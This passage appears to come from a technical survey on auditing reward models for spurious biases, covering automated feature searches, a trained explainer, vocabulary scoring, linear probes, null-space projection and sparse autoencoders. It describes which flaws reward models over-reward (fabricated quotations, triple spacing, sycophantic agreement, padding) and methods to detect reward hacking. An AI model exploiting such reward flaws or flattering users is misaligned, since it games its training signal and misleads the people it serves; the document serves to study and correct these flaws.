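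The rejected candidates show why one rewriter isn't enough. When prompts asked for TikTok ideas, the search suggested that the reward model favored long, multi-sentence bullets. The gap was 6.37 with GPT-5 mini's edits, which would have made it the largest of the seventeen biases, but 0.27 with Claude Haiku's. Before validation, the search used only GPT-5 mini to rewrite responses, so it could select features that merely suited GPT-5 mini's way of editing.

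The evidence for two of the confirmed biases is weaker than for the others. The researchers applied the two-rewriter rule separately to the reward model and the judge, so different pairs of rewriters can satisfy it. For encouragement to gather evidence, the reward gap was clearly positive with GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku, but slightly negative with Grok. The judge's preference was against the edits by GPT-5 mini and Grok, but slightly in favor of Claude Haiku's. Only GPT-5 mini's edits therefore combined a positive reward gap with a negative judge preference. The same is true of the second bias, toward listing mistakes that get people caught.

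To save money, the researchers compared each edited response with the original instead of using the double rewrite described in the previous section, so the measured bias could include the effect of any tidying by the rewriters. The researchers instructed the rewriters to leave mistakes alone, and a model that graded the edits gave most of them 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing only the target feature.

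A confirmed description can also be too narrow. The fake quotations came from questions about events that never happened. In one response, for example, the assistant said it couldn't verify whether a video game update had enabled play between consoles and computers, and the rewriter added a made-up statement from the game's developer. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference for invention, so they wrote their own description covering any specific but subtly false details about the event. The reward gap was 2.52, about twice the gap for quotations, and the judge's win rate was 0.156. Repairing only the preference for quotations might leave most of the problem in place, so it is worth reading the edited pairs and testing a more general description of whatever the search finds.

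### The same feature on different topics

The researchers searched by topic because a reward model may favor a feature on some prompts and penalize it on others. For example, adding lists changed Skywork-V2-8B's reward by only 0.02 on average on 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, but raised it by 2.30 on 64 requests for how-to guides. The preference for lists in how-to guides isn't necessarily a fault, since numbered steps help someone assembling a bookshelf, but an audit on the broad mixture would have missed it.

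Triple spacing varies even more. The search came upon it by accident, because one of the sampled responses on political topics contained a typo. The table follows the feature's ancestry through successive rounds:

| Feature | Reward gap | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
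| Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model penalized both early versions. They stayed in the search because the program drops at most 40% of the candidates for low bias strength in each round, so a candidate with a negative gap can remain if enough others do worse. A stricter rule would have removed the typing errors in the first round, and the search might never have reached the spacing.

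Wang and colleagues then tested triple spacing on all 20 topics. The gap was 2.37 for people seeking support for a conspiracy theory and 2.31 for questions about the model's consciousness. It was −2.20 for Python debugging, −2.34 for explanations of science and −3.68 for workplace emails. The gap was positive for 13 topics and negative for 7, and the unweighted average is 0.07. An auditor who pooled the topics would conclude that spacing doesn't affect the reward model's scores.

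A drawback of splitting the prompts by topic is that each topic needs its own search and its own correction for multiple tests. Wang and colleagues used synthetic prompts because they had trouble extracting clean, coherent topics from public chat logs, and they note that real users may ask different things.

### How much the search misses

A simpler method is to suggest many features at once, test them all, and keep the best. The researchers call this best-of-n search, where n is the number of suggested features rather than sampled responses. They compared it with three rounds of eight variations per survivor and five rounds of four variations, testing 320 features in each case. They scored each method by adding up the bias strengths of the features it found, giving less credit to a feature whose description resembled that of a stronger one. Five rounds scored highest and the single round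 scored lowest.

The comparison covers six topics with one run per method, and the researchers say that firm conclusions would need more runs. The longer searches also retest their surviving candidates on new prompts in each round, which the single-round search doesn't do, so some of their advantage may come from discarding lucky results rather than from better ideas.

Wang and colleagues tested what the suggestion step overlooks by planting biases in an ordinary reward model. They added a bonus whenever a response opened with a word like "Sure", contained section headers, or contained a list. They also added random noise to the rewards, then checked whether the language model suggested the planted feature. It often did, even when the noise was much larger than the bonus.

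If the model suggests "Sure" when the scores contain almost no trace of it, it is probably relying on general knowledge of how chatbots write rather than on the scores, as the researchers partly acknowledge. All three planted features are also commonly suspected biases, so the test can't show how well the method would detect an unfamiliar one.

The model suggested the planted feature much more often when a good number of responses had it and a good number did not. A feature missing from all the samples can't be suggested in the first round and has to arise through mutation, as triple spacing did. Each setting had only ten trials, so the exact success rates are uncertain. An auditor can make rare features more visible by sampling from several models, including early versions of the planned policy.

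### Training a model to explain the scores

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) trains a language model to make better suggestions about what a reward model favors. The explainer reads a prompt and two responses with different rewards, then describes what may have earned the higher reward. To test a description, another model adds the described behavior to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The description passes if the first edit raises the reward and the second lowers it.

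In one of their prompts, a user asks why cattle can fly. The explainer suggested that the reward model favored responses that answer directly before giving context. The lower-scoring response rambled about cattle being mammals, and adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its reward from 0.30 to 3.03. The higher-scoring response already opened with a denial, and moving that denial after the explanation lowered the reward from 7.06 to 5.75.

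Training has two stages. The explainer first learns to imitate descriptions written by GPT-4o. It then generates several candidates for each pair, and the researchers test them all. They use the results for direct preference optimization, a method for training a language model on chosen and rejected outputs, so that the explainer becomes more likely to produce descriptions like those that passed and less likely to produce ones like those that failed.

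The table shows how often descriptions passed in both directions for the reward model FsfairX, using 300 pairs that the explainer hadn't seen:

| Source of the descriptions | Passed both tests |
|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 35.6% |
| Explainer after imitation only | 32.3% |
| Explainer after both stages | 48.4% |

If each edit moved the reward up or down at random, about 25% of descriptions would pass. The trained explainer's pass rate is well above that, but more than half of its descriptions still fail. For the other two reward models in the study, the best explainers reached 41.4% and 45.3%. Like a win rate, a pass doesn't depend on how much the reward changes.

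The explainer describes anything the reward model favors, including good qualities such as a direct answer. To isolate biases, He and colleagues kept descriptions from 50 pairs only if they passed both tests and the reward model had chosen the response that people rejected. For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, GPT-5.5 grouped the remaining descriptions into six biases: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's context, drifting into adjacent topics, assertive phrasing, and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. In one example of the last, a response that predicts about 70% accuracy adds that it is "roughly 80–90%" confident, although nothing in the question supports that figure.

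These biases are more familiar than triple spacing. About a fifth of the explainer's training pairs came from two datasets built around reward hacking, including the pairs by Bharadwaj and colleagues, so the explainer may be better at recognizing known biases than at finding new ones. Its advantage is speed. After a few hours of training on a single graphics processor, it can describe a new pair in one step.

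### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Researchers can also search without any suggestions. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. For each of ten reward models, they scored every token in the model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and sorted the answers by score. There were about 128,000 answers for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

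Two reward models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The one built on Gemma ranked "LOVE" highest and slurs and words for violence lowest. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" highest, and its lowest places went mostly to fragments of computer code. Both ranked words for minority groups near the bottom. The researchers suspect that these words appear mostly in unsafe or rejected training examples, so the reward model learns to penalize the words themselves.

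The human baseline came from a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th out of more than 7,000 items, whereas its average rank across the reward models was 6,591. The visitors aren't a representative sample, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. For answers to a question about the best thing ever, this held for all ten reward models, but for only two after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. For answers to a question about the worst thing ever, the link with frequency held for eight models even with that control.

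One-word answers to odd questions are very different from what a policy normally writes. The score a reward model gives "homosexuals" as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is doesn't show how the model would score a paragraph about marriage law. Such a finding is best used as a hypothesis for a paired test, such as one comparing responses that are identical except for the group they mention.

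Trying every combination of several tokens would take too long, so the researchers used an algorithm that follows the reward model's gradients to find promising substitutions. This requires access to the weights. With the Gemma-based model, "LOVE" on its own scored 4.6, while the same word between bold markers scored 9.0. A search that began with no hypothesis about formatting had arrived at one of the best-known biases. (Training a policy to find high-scoring bad responses is another way to reach longer text, and belongs with the pilot runs.)

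The follow-up paper *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) traced the difference between "love" and "freedom" to the base language models. Reward models built on Llama ranked words about achievement and independence higher than those built on Gemma did, and words about relationships lower. The difference persisted when the researchers trained both kinds on the same preference data with the same settings, so inspecting that data would not reveal it. Comparing the rankings of reward models with different base models might, and doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what to look for.

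### When the judge has the same blind spot

Wang and colleagues count a feature as a bias only if the judge model prefers responses without it. This excludes harmless habits as well as good qualities. In the Python topic, ending with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9 with every rewriter, but the phrase's win rate with the judge was exactly 0.50, so it didn't qualify. It is still a spurious feature, so an auditor who wants to catch verbal tics should keep features on which the judge is neutral.

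A more serious problem arises when the judge and the reward model favor the same flaw. The flaw's win rate will then be above 0.5, and the search will mistake it for a good quality and discard it. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, for example, the search could hardly have reported a bias toward bold text, because GPT-4 Turbo strongly favored bold text in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues reply that human judgments are expensive and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 broadly agrees with human values. They expect the choice of judge to matter little if the judge is capable and well aligned, and they print examples of the edited pairs so that readers can see the flaws. The examples are mostly convincing. One edited response, which gains 2.8 points of reward, tells somebody who believes that Tupac is hiding in Cuba to consider seeing a mental health professional. That is a strange suggestion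 to reward so much, although it could be defended for a user in real distress.

However, reading the final list only catches false alarms. It can't recover a feature the judge approved, because that feature never reaches the list.

Adding more judges helps less when their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language model judges, so the ten carry about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate frontier models, even when they came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between language models and another kind of automated judge, and switching to the vendors' higher-tier models didn't remove the correlation.

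Some of these shared errors concern features an auditor would be looking for. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), language models' ratings of a response's verbosity correlated with its length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Judges also tend to accept a wrong answer when they would have made the same mistake, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). If a reward model favors a popular misconception that the judge shares, the search won't flag it.

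None of these four studies compared a judge with a reward model during a bias search, so nobody knows how many biases a search misses this way. Judges and reward models seem likely to share some biases, since reward models start from similar pretrained language models and often learn from labels that other language models wrote.

He et al. avoid this problem by comparing the reward model with human labels, but their filter will miss any flattery that the annotators also preferred.

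Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. For a bias search, an auditor could plant known flaws in good responses, such as a false claim or unearned praise, and check that the judge prefers the originals. The auditor could also rank the candidates by bias strength before the judge sees them and have a person read the top of the list. The search starts with only 64 candidates per topic, so this would take about an afternoon for a handful of topics.

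## Probing the reward model's activations

The tests described so far need only the reward model's scores. An auditor who has the weights can also examine its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. A linear probe is a direction in the space of activations that separates inputs with a feature from inputs without it. Probes can show which layers contain information about the feature. They also let the auditor remove the feature from the activations and see whether the reward changes.

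### Finding a direction and removing it

The simplest probe is the difference of means. The auditor collects the activations $h_i^+$ of responses with the feature and $h_j^-$ of responses without it, subtracts one average from the other, and scales the result to length one:

$$p = \frac{\bar h^+ - \bar h^-}{\lVert \bar h^+ - \bar h^- \rVert}$$

The product $p^\top h$ measures how far an activation extends in that direction. Null-space projection subtracts this component:

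$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

A strength of $\alpha = 1$ removes the whole component and 0.5 removes half of it. Anything above 1 overshoots and reverses its sign.

This example uses two dimensions, though real activations have thousands. Suppose the activations average (5, 4) for verbose responses and (1, 1) for concise ones. The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives $p = (0.8, 0.6)$. Let the reward be $0.5h_1 + h_2$. A concise answer at (1, 2) then scores 2.5, and its verbose version at (5, 5) scores 7.5. Their components along $p$ are 2 and 7. Subtracting these components moves both answers to (−0.6, 0.8), where the reward is 0.5, so the verbose version loses its five-point advantage.

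Most scalar reward models compute $r = w^\top h + b$ from the final activation. For such a model, the effect of removing a direction at that point is

$$r(h_{\text{null}}) = r(h) - \alpha\,(p^\top h)(w^\top p)$$

This is the same as replacing the reward head's weights $w$ with $w - \alpha(w^\top p)\,p$. The edit can also weaken useful signals. In the example, suppose correcting a mistake moves an answer's activation by (0, 2). This raises the reward by 2 before the removal but by only 0.8 afterwards, because part of the movement is along the length direction.

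### Features that don't affect the reward

The formula shows why an accurate probe isn't evidence of a bias. If $w^\top p$ is zero, removing the direction leaves the reward unchanged, however well the probe separates the two groups. With a reward of $0.6h_1 - 0.8h_2$, both answers in the example would score −1, although the probe would distinguish them just as well. Reward models start from language models, whose activations carry a lot of information about a text, so an auditor should expect the activations to encode length whether or not the reward depends on it.

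For a probe in an earlier layer, $w^\top p$ isn't enough to determine whether the reward depends on the probed feature, because later layers transform the activation before it reaches the reward head. The auditor has to edit the activation, run the rest of the model, and measure how the reward changes.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* shows that editing neurons correlated with spurious features doesn't always reduce a reward model's bias toward those features. The researchers looked for neurons whose activations correlated with length, formatting or words copied from the prompt. Most were in early layers, where Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) also located formatting features in *SteerRM*. The researchers then fixed these neurons at their median values and used the edited reward models to label preference data. With GRM, a reward model with 2 billion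 parameters, the response with more exclamation marks won 61.9% of the time, down from 67.6%. With FsfairX, the response with more bold text won 68.3% of the time, up from 67.1%, and the win rate for longer responses hardly changed. The paper suggests that the FsfairX edit was too small, since it changed about 1,900 neurons compared with 21,500 in GRM. An auditor could not have predicted from the correlations alone which edit would work.

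*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compares two ways of finding the parts of a reward model that matter. The first calculates how much each part adds to the final activation in the direction of $w$. The second, activation patching, reruns the model with a part's output replaced by its output for the other response in a preference pair. For one pair scored by an older Skywork model, the last feed-forward block made the largest contribution, 5.6 points, but patching the first block had the largest effect, 30.3 points. Across 64 parts, the rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.26 for the Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM. These averages come from only three pairs per model, so the exact values mean little, but the disagreement is a good reason not to treat a contribution as a causal effect.

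A direction may also encode more than the feature it is named for. Nadaf extracted one direction for confidence and another for hedging, and adding either to the Skywork model's activations raised the reward by a similar amount. Since the two features are roughly opposites, the directions probably share something else that raises the reward.

### Fein and colleagues' recipe

Fein and colleagues tested removal on the five reward models from their bias measurements. They took the final-layer activation at the last token, just before the reward head, and built difference-of-means probes from contrasting responses:

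| Feature | Responses with the feature | Responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Verbose correct solution | Concise correct solution |
| Hedging | Answer with an expression of doubt | Same answer stated directly |
| Position | Correct option in a given position | Correct option in another position |
| Agreement | Answer the user suggested | A different answer |

The probes for the multiple-choice question sets were built from 500 questions (1,172 for BigBench) and tested on others. $\alpha$ was 1 everywhere except in a test of confidence ratings.

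Position needs several probes, one for each option. If two probes point partly the same way, subtracting both components would remove the shared part twice. Gram–Schmidt orthogonalization prevents this by keeping the first direction and removing from each later one whatever overlaps with those before it:

$$q_k = \text{normalize}\Big(p_k - \sum_{j<k}(q_j^\top p_k)\,q_j\Big), \qquad h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\sum_k (q_k^\top h)\,q_k$$

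### What removal changed

The table shows the results of the length test before and after removal, as accuracy with verbose correct solutions minus accuracy with concise ones, in percentage points:

| Reward model | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −6.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 |

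The same procedure corrects either a preference for length or a penalty on it, because the sign of $w^\top p$ determines which way the reward moves. DeBERTa's accuracy with verbose solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, no better than guessing.

Removing the hedging direction cut the average accuracy penalty for a hedged correct answer from 22.6 points to about zero. It also made the reward depend more on whether the model could identify the correct answer. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B originally scored the plain version of a correct answer above the hedged version almost every time. After the removal, it did so for 65% of the questions it had ranked correctly and 34% of the others.

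The results for position were mixed. On the multiple-choice math questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at about 7.6.

These test questions closely resemble the ones used to build the probes. The researchers also applied the length probe to RewardBench 2 to see whether it works on other text. The correlation between DeBERTa's reward and response length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. The correlation rose for the four newer models, most clearly for AllenAI-Llama-8B, from 0.369 to 0.441. The researchers consider this increase a partial correction of those models' penalty on long answers. That is hard to verify because the correlations pool responses to different prompts and were already positive.

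A best-of-64 test on AlpacaEval prompts gives better evidence because it compares only responses to the same prompt. The researchers built new probes from the two longest and two shortest responses to each of 293 prompts, then tested them on 512 other prompts. The average absolute correlation between reward and length within prompts fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Another method, which fits one relationship between length and reward across all prompts, cut the pooled correlation from 0.32 to 0.04 but left the within-prompt correlation at 0.12.

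The researchers also compared the responses chosen before and after the removal, using a win rate that adjusts for length. Removal improved the choices of four reward models, but AllenAI-Llama-8B's new choices won only 46% of the time. Its probe may have removed something useful, because the longest and shortest responses to a prompt differ in more than length. On math problems, removal raised average best-of-64 accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. All the gain came from DeBERTa, and no other model's accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points.

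Removing the length, position or hedging directions, separately or together, had little effect on general accuracy. The five models averaged 70.1% on RewardBench 2 before removal and between 69.3% and 70.1% after it. The statistical test allows for a loss of up to five points, which is about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard, but the largest loss for any single model was only about two points.

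Editing a reward model can change the scale of its rewards with little effect on its accuracy. Removing the position directions from Skywork-Qwen-8B left its accuracy almost unchanged but shrank the average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses from 10.7 to 6.9. Because shrinking the rewards acts like raising $\beta$, a policy trained on the edited model might show less of every bias for that reason alone. Anyone comparing policies trained on the original and edited models should therefore rescale the rewards or adjust $\beta$.

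### Removing too much

Fein and colleagues also added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer. A well-calibrated reward model should favor high confidence on questions where it ranks the correct answer first and lower confidence on the others. The table shows the rank correlation between the confidence level the reward model favored and whether it ranked the correct answer first. The last three columns show this correlation after removing the confidence directions at different strengths.

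| Reward model | Original | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1.0$ | $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for both Qwen-based models but cut it by more than half for both Llama-based ones. The Llama-based models' preferences about confidence were already fairly well matched to their accuracy, so removing the directions discarded useful information. Removing them at half strength helped AllenAI-Llama-8B, but Skywork-Llama-8B's gain of 0.003 is within the margin of error. An auditor has to choose $\alpha$ separately for each reward model, using examples that don't appear in the final test.

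### The failure with sycophancy

Removal worked worst on agreement with the user. The next table averages the results over four equally weighted question sets. Wrong suggestions come with questions the reward model originally got right, and correct suggestions with questions it got wrong.

| Reward model | Follows a wrong suggestion | Follows a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3% → 64.4% | 43.5% → 29.0% |
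| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6% → 34.8% | 47.3% → 25.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8% → 18.3% | 43.6% → 25.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9% → 50.1% | 81.8% → 28.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3% → 24.5% | 39.2% → 26.5% |

Harmful agreement fell by about 6 points on average and helpful agreement by about 24. On math, AllenAI-Llama-8B followed wrong suggestions more often after the removal (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and correct ones far less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

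The choice of examples may be part of the trouble, because they contrast agreement with disagreement regardless of whether the user is right. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had a similar problem when they trained a probe on opinion questions, where every agreement counted as sycophantic. The probe penalized all agreement. They added questions about whether a film review was positive or negative, and labeled agreement with a correct user as non-sycophantic. A probe at a middle layer then classified 94% of unseen examples correctly.

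Instead of removing a direction, they subtracted the probe's sycophancy score $S$ from the reward:

$$\hat r = r - \lambda S$$

They then used best-of-n sampling, with n up to 32, to choose feedback on poems. With the original reward from UltraRM, an open reward model, increasing n made the chosen feedback depend more on whether the user said they liked the poem, but with the penalty added, increasing n made it depend less.

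This success doesn't show that UltraRM's reward depended on the probe's direction, because subtracting $S$ adds a new penalty either way. With Starling-RM, for example, best-of-n already reduced sycophancy without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further.

### Which biases resist a linear fix

Fein and colleagues divide biases into low-complexity ones, which can be reduced by removing linear directions, and high-complexity ones, which are hard to reduce this way. They put length, hedging and position in the first group, and sycophancy and preferences for particular models' writing styles in the second.

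An appendix gives further evidence from iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier to detect a feature, removes the direction it uses, and trains another classifier on what remains. If a single direction carries all the linear information, the second classifier should do no better than chance. The table gives the range of AUCs across the five reward models. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random example with the feature above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

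| Distinction | First classifier | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose or concise | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedged or direct | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position of the correct option | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Agreement with a wrong or a right user | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Model style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

The row on agreement compares agreement with users who are wrong to agreement with users who are right, which is a different distinction from the one in the removal experiment. In most of the models, the classifier distinguishes poorly between these two kinds of agreement. This helps explain the failure, because if their activations are similar, an edit along one direction can't easily reduce one kind without also reducing the other.

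The two groups overlap, though. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the first classifier scored 0.64 on position and 0.61 on agreement, yet only position counts as a low-complexity bias. Removing one direction left style close to chance in four of the five models, much like hedging. The researchers say their categories record which biases a linear fix can reduce, not how the reward model represents them, and the results support this narrower interpretation better than a stronger one.

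A probe's failure at the final layer doesn't prove that a reward model lacks a separate representation of sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) studied models that generate text, using questions the models could answer correctly without a user's suggestion. The study built one direction for agreement with users who were wrong and another for agreement with users who were right. In early layers of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the two directions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity dropped to 0.07 by layer 25 and rose again after layer 30.

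They could also change one kind of agreement without much affecting the other. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement shifted that behavior by an average of 16.6 points across layers, while the largest change in any other behavior averaged 1.0 point. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) probes individual attention heads as well as whole layers, and also tests the directions by intervening on them.

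Reward models may not behave the same way, because training them to predict preferences changes their activations. To test this, researchers could build Vennemeyer and colleagues' two directions at every layer of a reward model, remove the sycophantic one at the layer where the two are furthest apart, and again measure agreement with users who are wrong and users who are right. If agreement with users who are right survived, the choice of layer would explain the earlier failure at the final layer.

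### Flagging responses without naming a feature

All of these probes need examples of a feature the auditor already suspects. Other methods use activations to identify suspicious responses instead. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model with a compressed internal representation meant to keep only information relevant to preferences. In this representation, responses that exploit the reward appear as outliers relative to the reference policy's responses. The paper measures how far each response lies from them using Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the reference policy's responses vary in each direction.

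*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains a separate network, the auditor, to recognize exploitative responses from the reward model's activations. Its training examples come from a model optimized for high rewards. A response is more likely to count as exploitative if it outscores the preferred response and differs from it in a direction unlike the usual difference between chosen and rejected responses. This test could miss a flaw that human labelers favored, because the flaw would be part of that usual difference.

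Both methods depend on responses from a model that is already optimizing the reward, and a flag doesn't identify the feature responsible. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also avoid naming features, by training the reward model to separate the information it needs for the reward from everything else. This requires training a new reward model, and the auditor still has to find out what each part contains.

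## Sparse autoencoders on reward models and preference data

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of features from a model's activations without the labeled examples that a probe needs. The auditor then works out which features affect the reward and what they mean. In principle, this could reveal biases that nobody has thought to test for. So far, researchers have mostly used SAEs to locate or remove features they had already decided to look for.

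### From an activation to a list of features

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list $z$ of feature strengths, most of which are zero. The decoder uses those strengths to rebuild the activation:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Each column $f_j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. Training minimizes the squared error $\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2$. TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. Some SAEs instead set only the negative values to zero and add a penalty $\lambda\sum_j |z_j|$ to the loss, which encourages the network to use few features at a time.

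An SAE with $b = 0$ and feature directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6) can rebuild the activation (4, 3) from the first two directions with strengths 4 and 3, or from the third alone with strength 5. The penalty is $7\lambda$ with two features and $5\lambda$ with one, so training favors the single feature. In the previous section's example, (0.8, 0.6) was the direction that separated verbose from concise responses. The SAE can learn this direction without anyone labeling responses as verbose.

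### Connecting a feature to the reward

To test whether the reward depends on a feature, the auditor can ablate it, which means removing its contribution $z_j f_j$ from the activation and running the rest of the model. This takes a separate run for every feature, which is slow when there are tens of thousands. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient of the reward:

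$$\Delta r_j \approx -z_j\,\frac{\partial r}{\partial z_j}$$

This assumes the reward changes linearly as the feature's strength falls to zero. Suppose a feature raises the reward by an amount equal to its strength, up to a maximum of 1. At strength 3 the gradient is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, but removing the feature would lower the reward by 1. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several strengths. With four steps, at 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3, the gradients are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.25, and multiplying it by the change in strength, −3, gives an estimate of −0.75.

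Attribution patching is therefore good for shortlisting features, and ablation can confirm which of them matter. Neither method shows what a feature represents. To find out, the auditor reads the text that activates the feature most, guesses its meaning, and edits some responses to see whether the feature's activation and the reward change as expected.

### Riggs and Brinkmann's preference model

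In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) followed these steps with a reward model, also called a preference model. The model was built on GPT-J, an older language model, and trained on Anthropic's HH dataset of human judgments about helpful and harmless responses. Riggs and Brinkmann trained an SAE with 32,000 features at each of six layers.

They scored the dataset's roughly 160,000 pairs and kept the 2,000 with the largest reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Attribution patching with four gradient steps narrowed the 32,000 features to 300, which they ablated one at a time. This took about a hundredth of the computation needed to ablate every feature. They then wrote short responses to test what the most important features meant.

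| Feature active on | Effect on the reward | Result of ablation |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Lowers it | Raised one response from 4.79 to 6.02, but didn't explain the whole penalty |
| Repeated text | Lowers it | Closed part of the gap, and more of it when combined with a second feature |
| Parts of web addresses | Lowers it | Left a gap even after removing five features |
| "Thank you" followed by "No problem!" | Raises it | Fully canceled the gain in only two test responses |
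| Admitting that the user is right | Raises it | Removing three features canceled part of the gain |

In one test, the intended answer, "I don't know", scored −7.19, lower than the irrelevant statement that Paris is the capital of France. In other tests, the model could gain a lot of reward by answering a simple factual question and then conceding that it had been wrong and the user was right.

Ablation often closed only part of the gap because the test responses differed in more than one way. For example, the short "I don't know" answers also lacked punctuation, which lowered their reward. Another cause is feature splitting, in which an SAE spreads one concept over several features. The second repetition feature was active on punctuation after repeated text, and its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.14 with the first. The effect of ablating a single feature can therefore be much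 smaller than the bias strength measured by a paired test, so the two measures aren't interchangeable.

Riggs and Brinkmann also found features for film titles and famous people that seemed to matter, but they couldn't get the expected results by editing text. They searched only the pairs with the largest reward gaps, so they would have missed features that matter only in other pairs.

### The objection in the comments

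A reader of the post asked whether the SAEs were necessary. Developers already read high-scoring responses, notice what they have in common, and test their guesses by editing text, which is how they found the preference for length. Riggs replied that the current method probably wasn't good at finding unknown biases in a large dataset, although more computation and better SAEs could improve it.

When the reader pressed the point, Riggs suggested a more limited use. Someone who shortens a response to test for length bias may also remove a punctuation mark that raises the reward. Comparing the SAE features of the two versions would reveal this unintended change. This is a sensible way to check the edited pairs that paired tests and automated searches depend on, but Riggs didn't compare it with reading the pairs.

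Another reader searched the training data for some of the strings and counted how often they appeared in chosen and rejected responses. The counts, especially for web addresses, partly explained the reward model's preferences. Counting did not require an SAE, although earlier SAE results had guided the choice of strings.

The same reader wondered whether the odd test responses were unlike anything in the training data. Riggs thought this was likely for the responses with added thanks, because the assistant in the dataset probably never thanked the user and then replied to its own thanks. A policy that so rarely does this might never discover the extra reward.

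### Finding safety features in a reward model

Later researchers have used SAEs both to inspect finished reward models and to build new ones. Only the inspection studies apply directly to an auditor who has to approve a particular reward model. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs, then inspected them with SAEs. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with at most 64 active at once.

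To find features related to safety, they added up each feature's activation over all the chosen responses ($h_i^+$) and all the rejected ones ($h_i^-$), then calculated

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

where $C$ is the average of $h^+ + h^-$ over all features. If $C$ is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.40, while one with totals of 3 and 1 scores 0.02. This prevents rare features from reaching the top by chance, but it would also push down a rare and serious bias.

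GPT-4o then rated the top features from 1 to 5 for their relevance to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 that scored 5. On a random sample of 500 features, over 80% of GPT-4o's ratings were identical to human ratings. The filtering was meant to discard features that separate chosen from rejected responses but have nothing to do with safety, so an auditor looking for spurious features should read the discarded ones.

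The description of the top-ranked feature also needs checking. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful material, yet its score was +0.59, meaning it was more active in the chosen responses. Perhaps it activates on refusals that mention the harmful subject. Editing a few responses could show whether it does.

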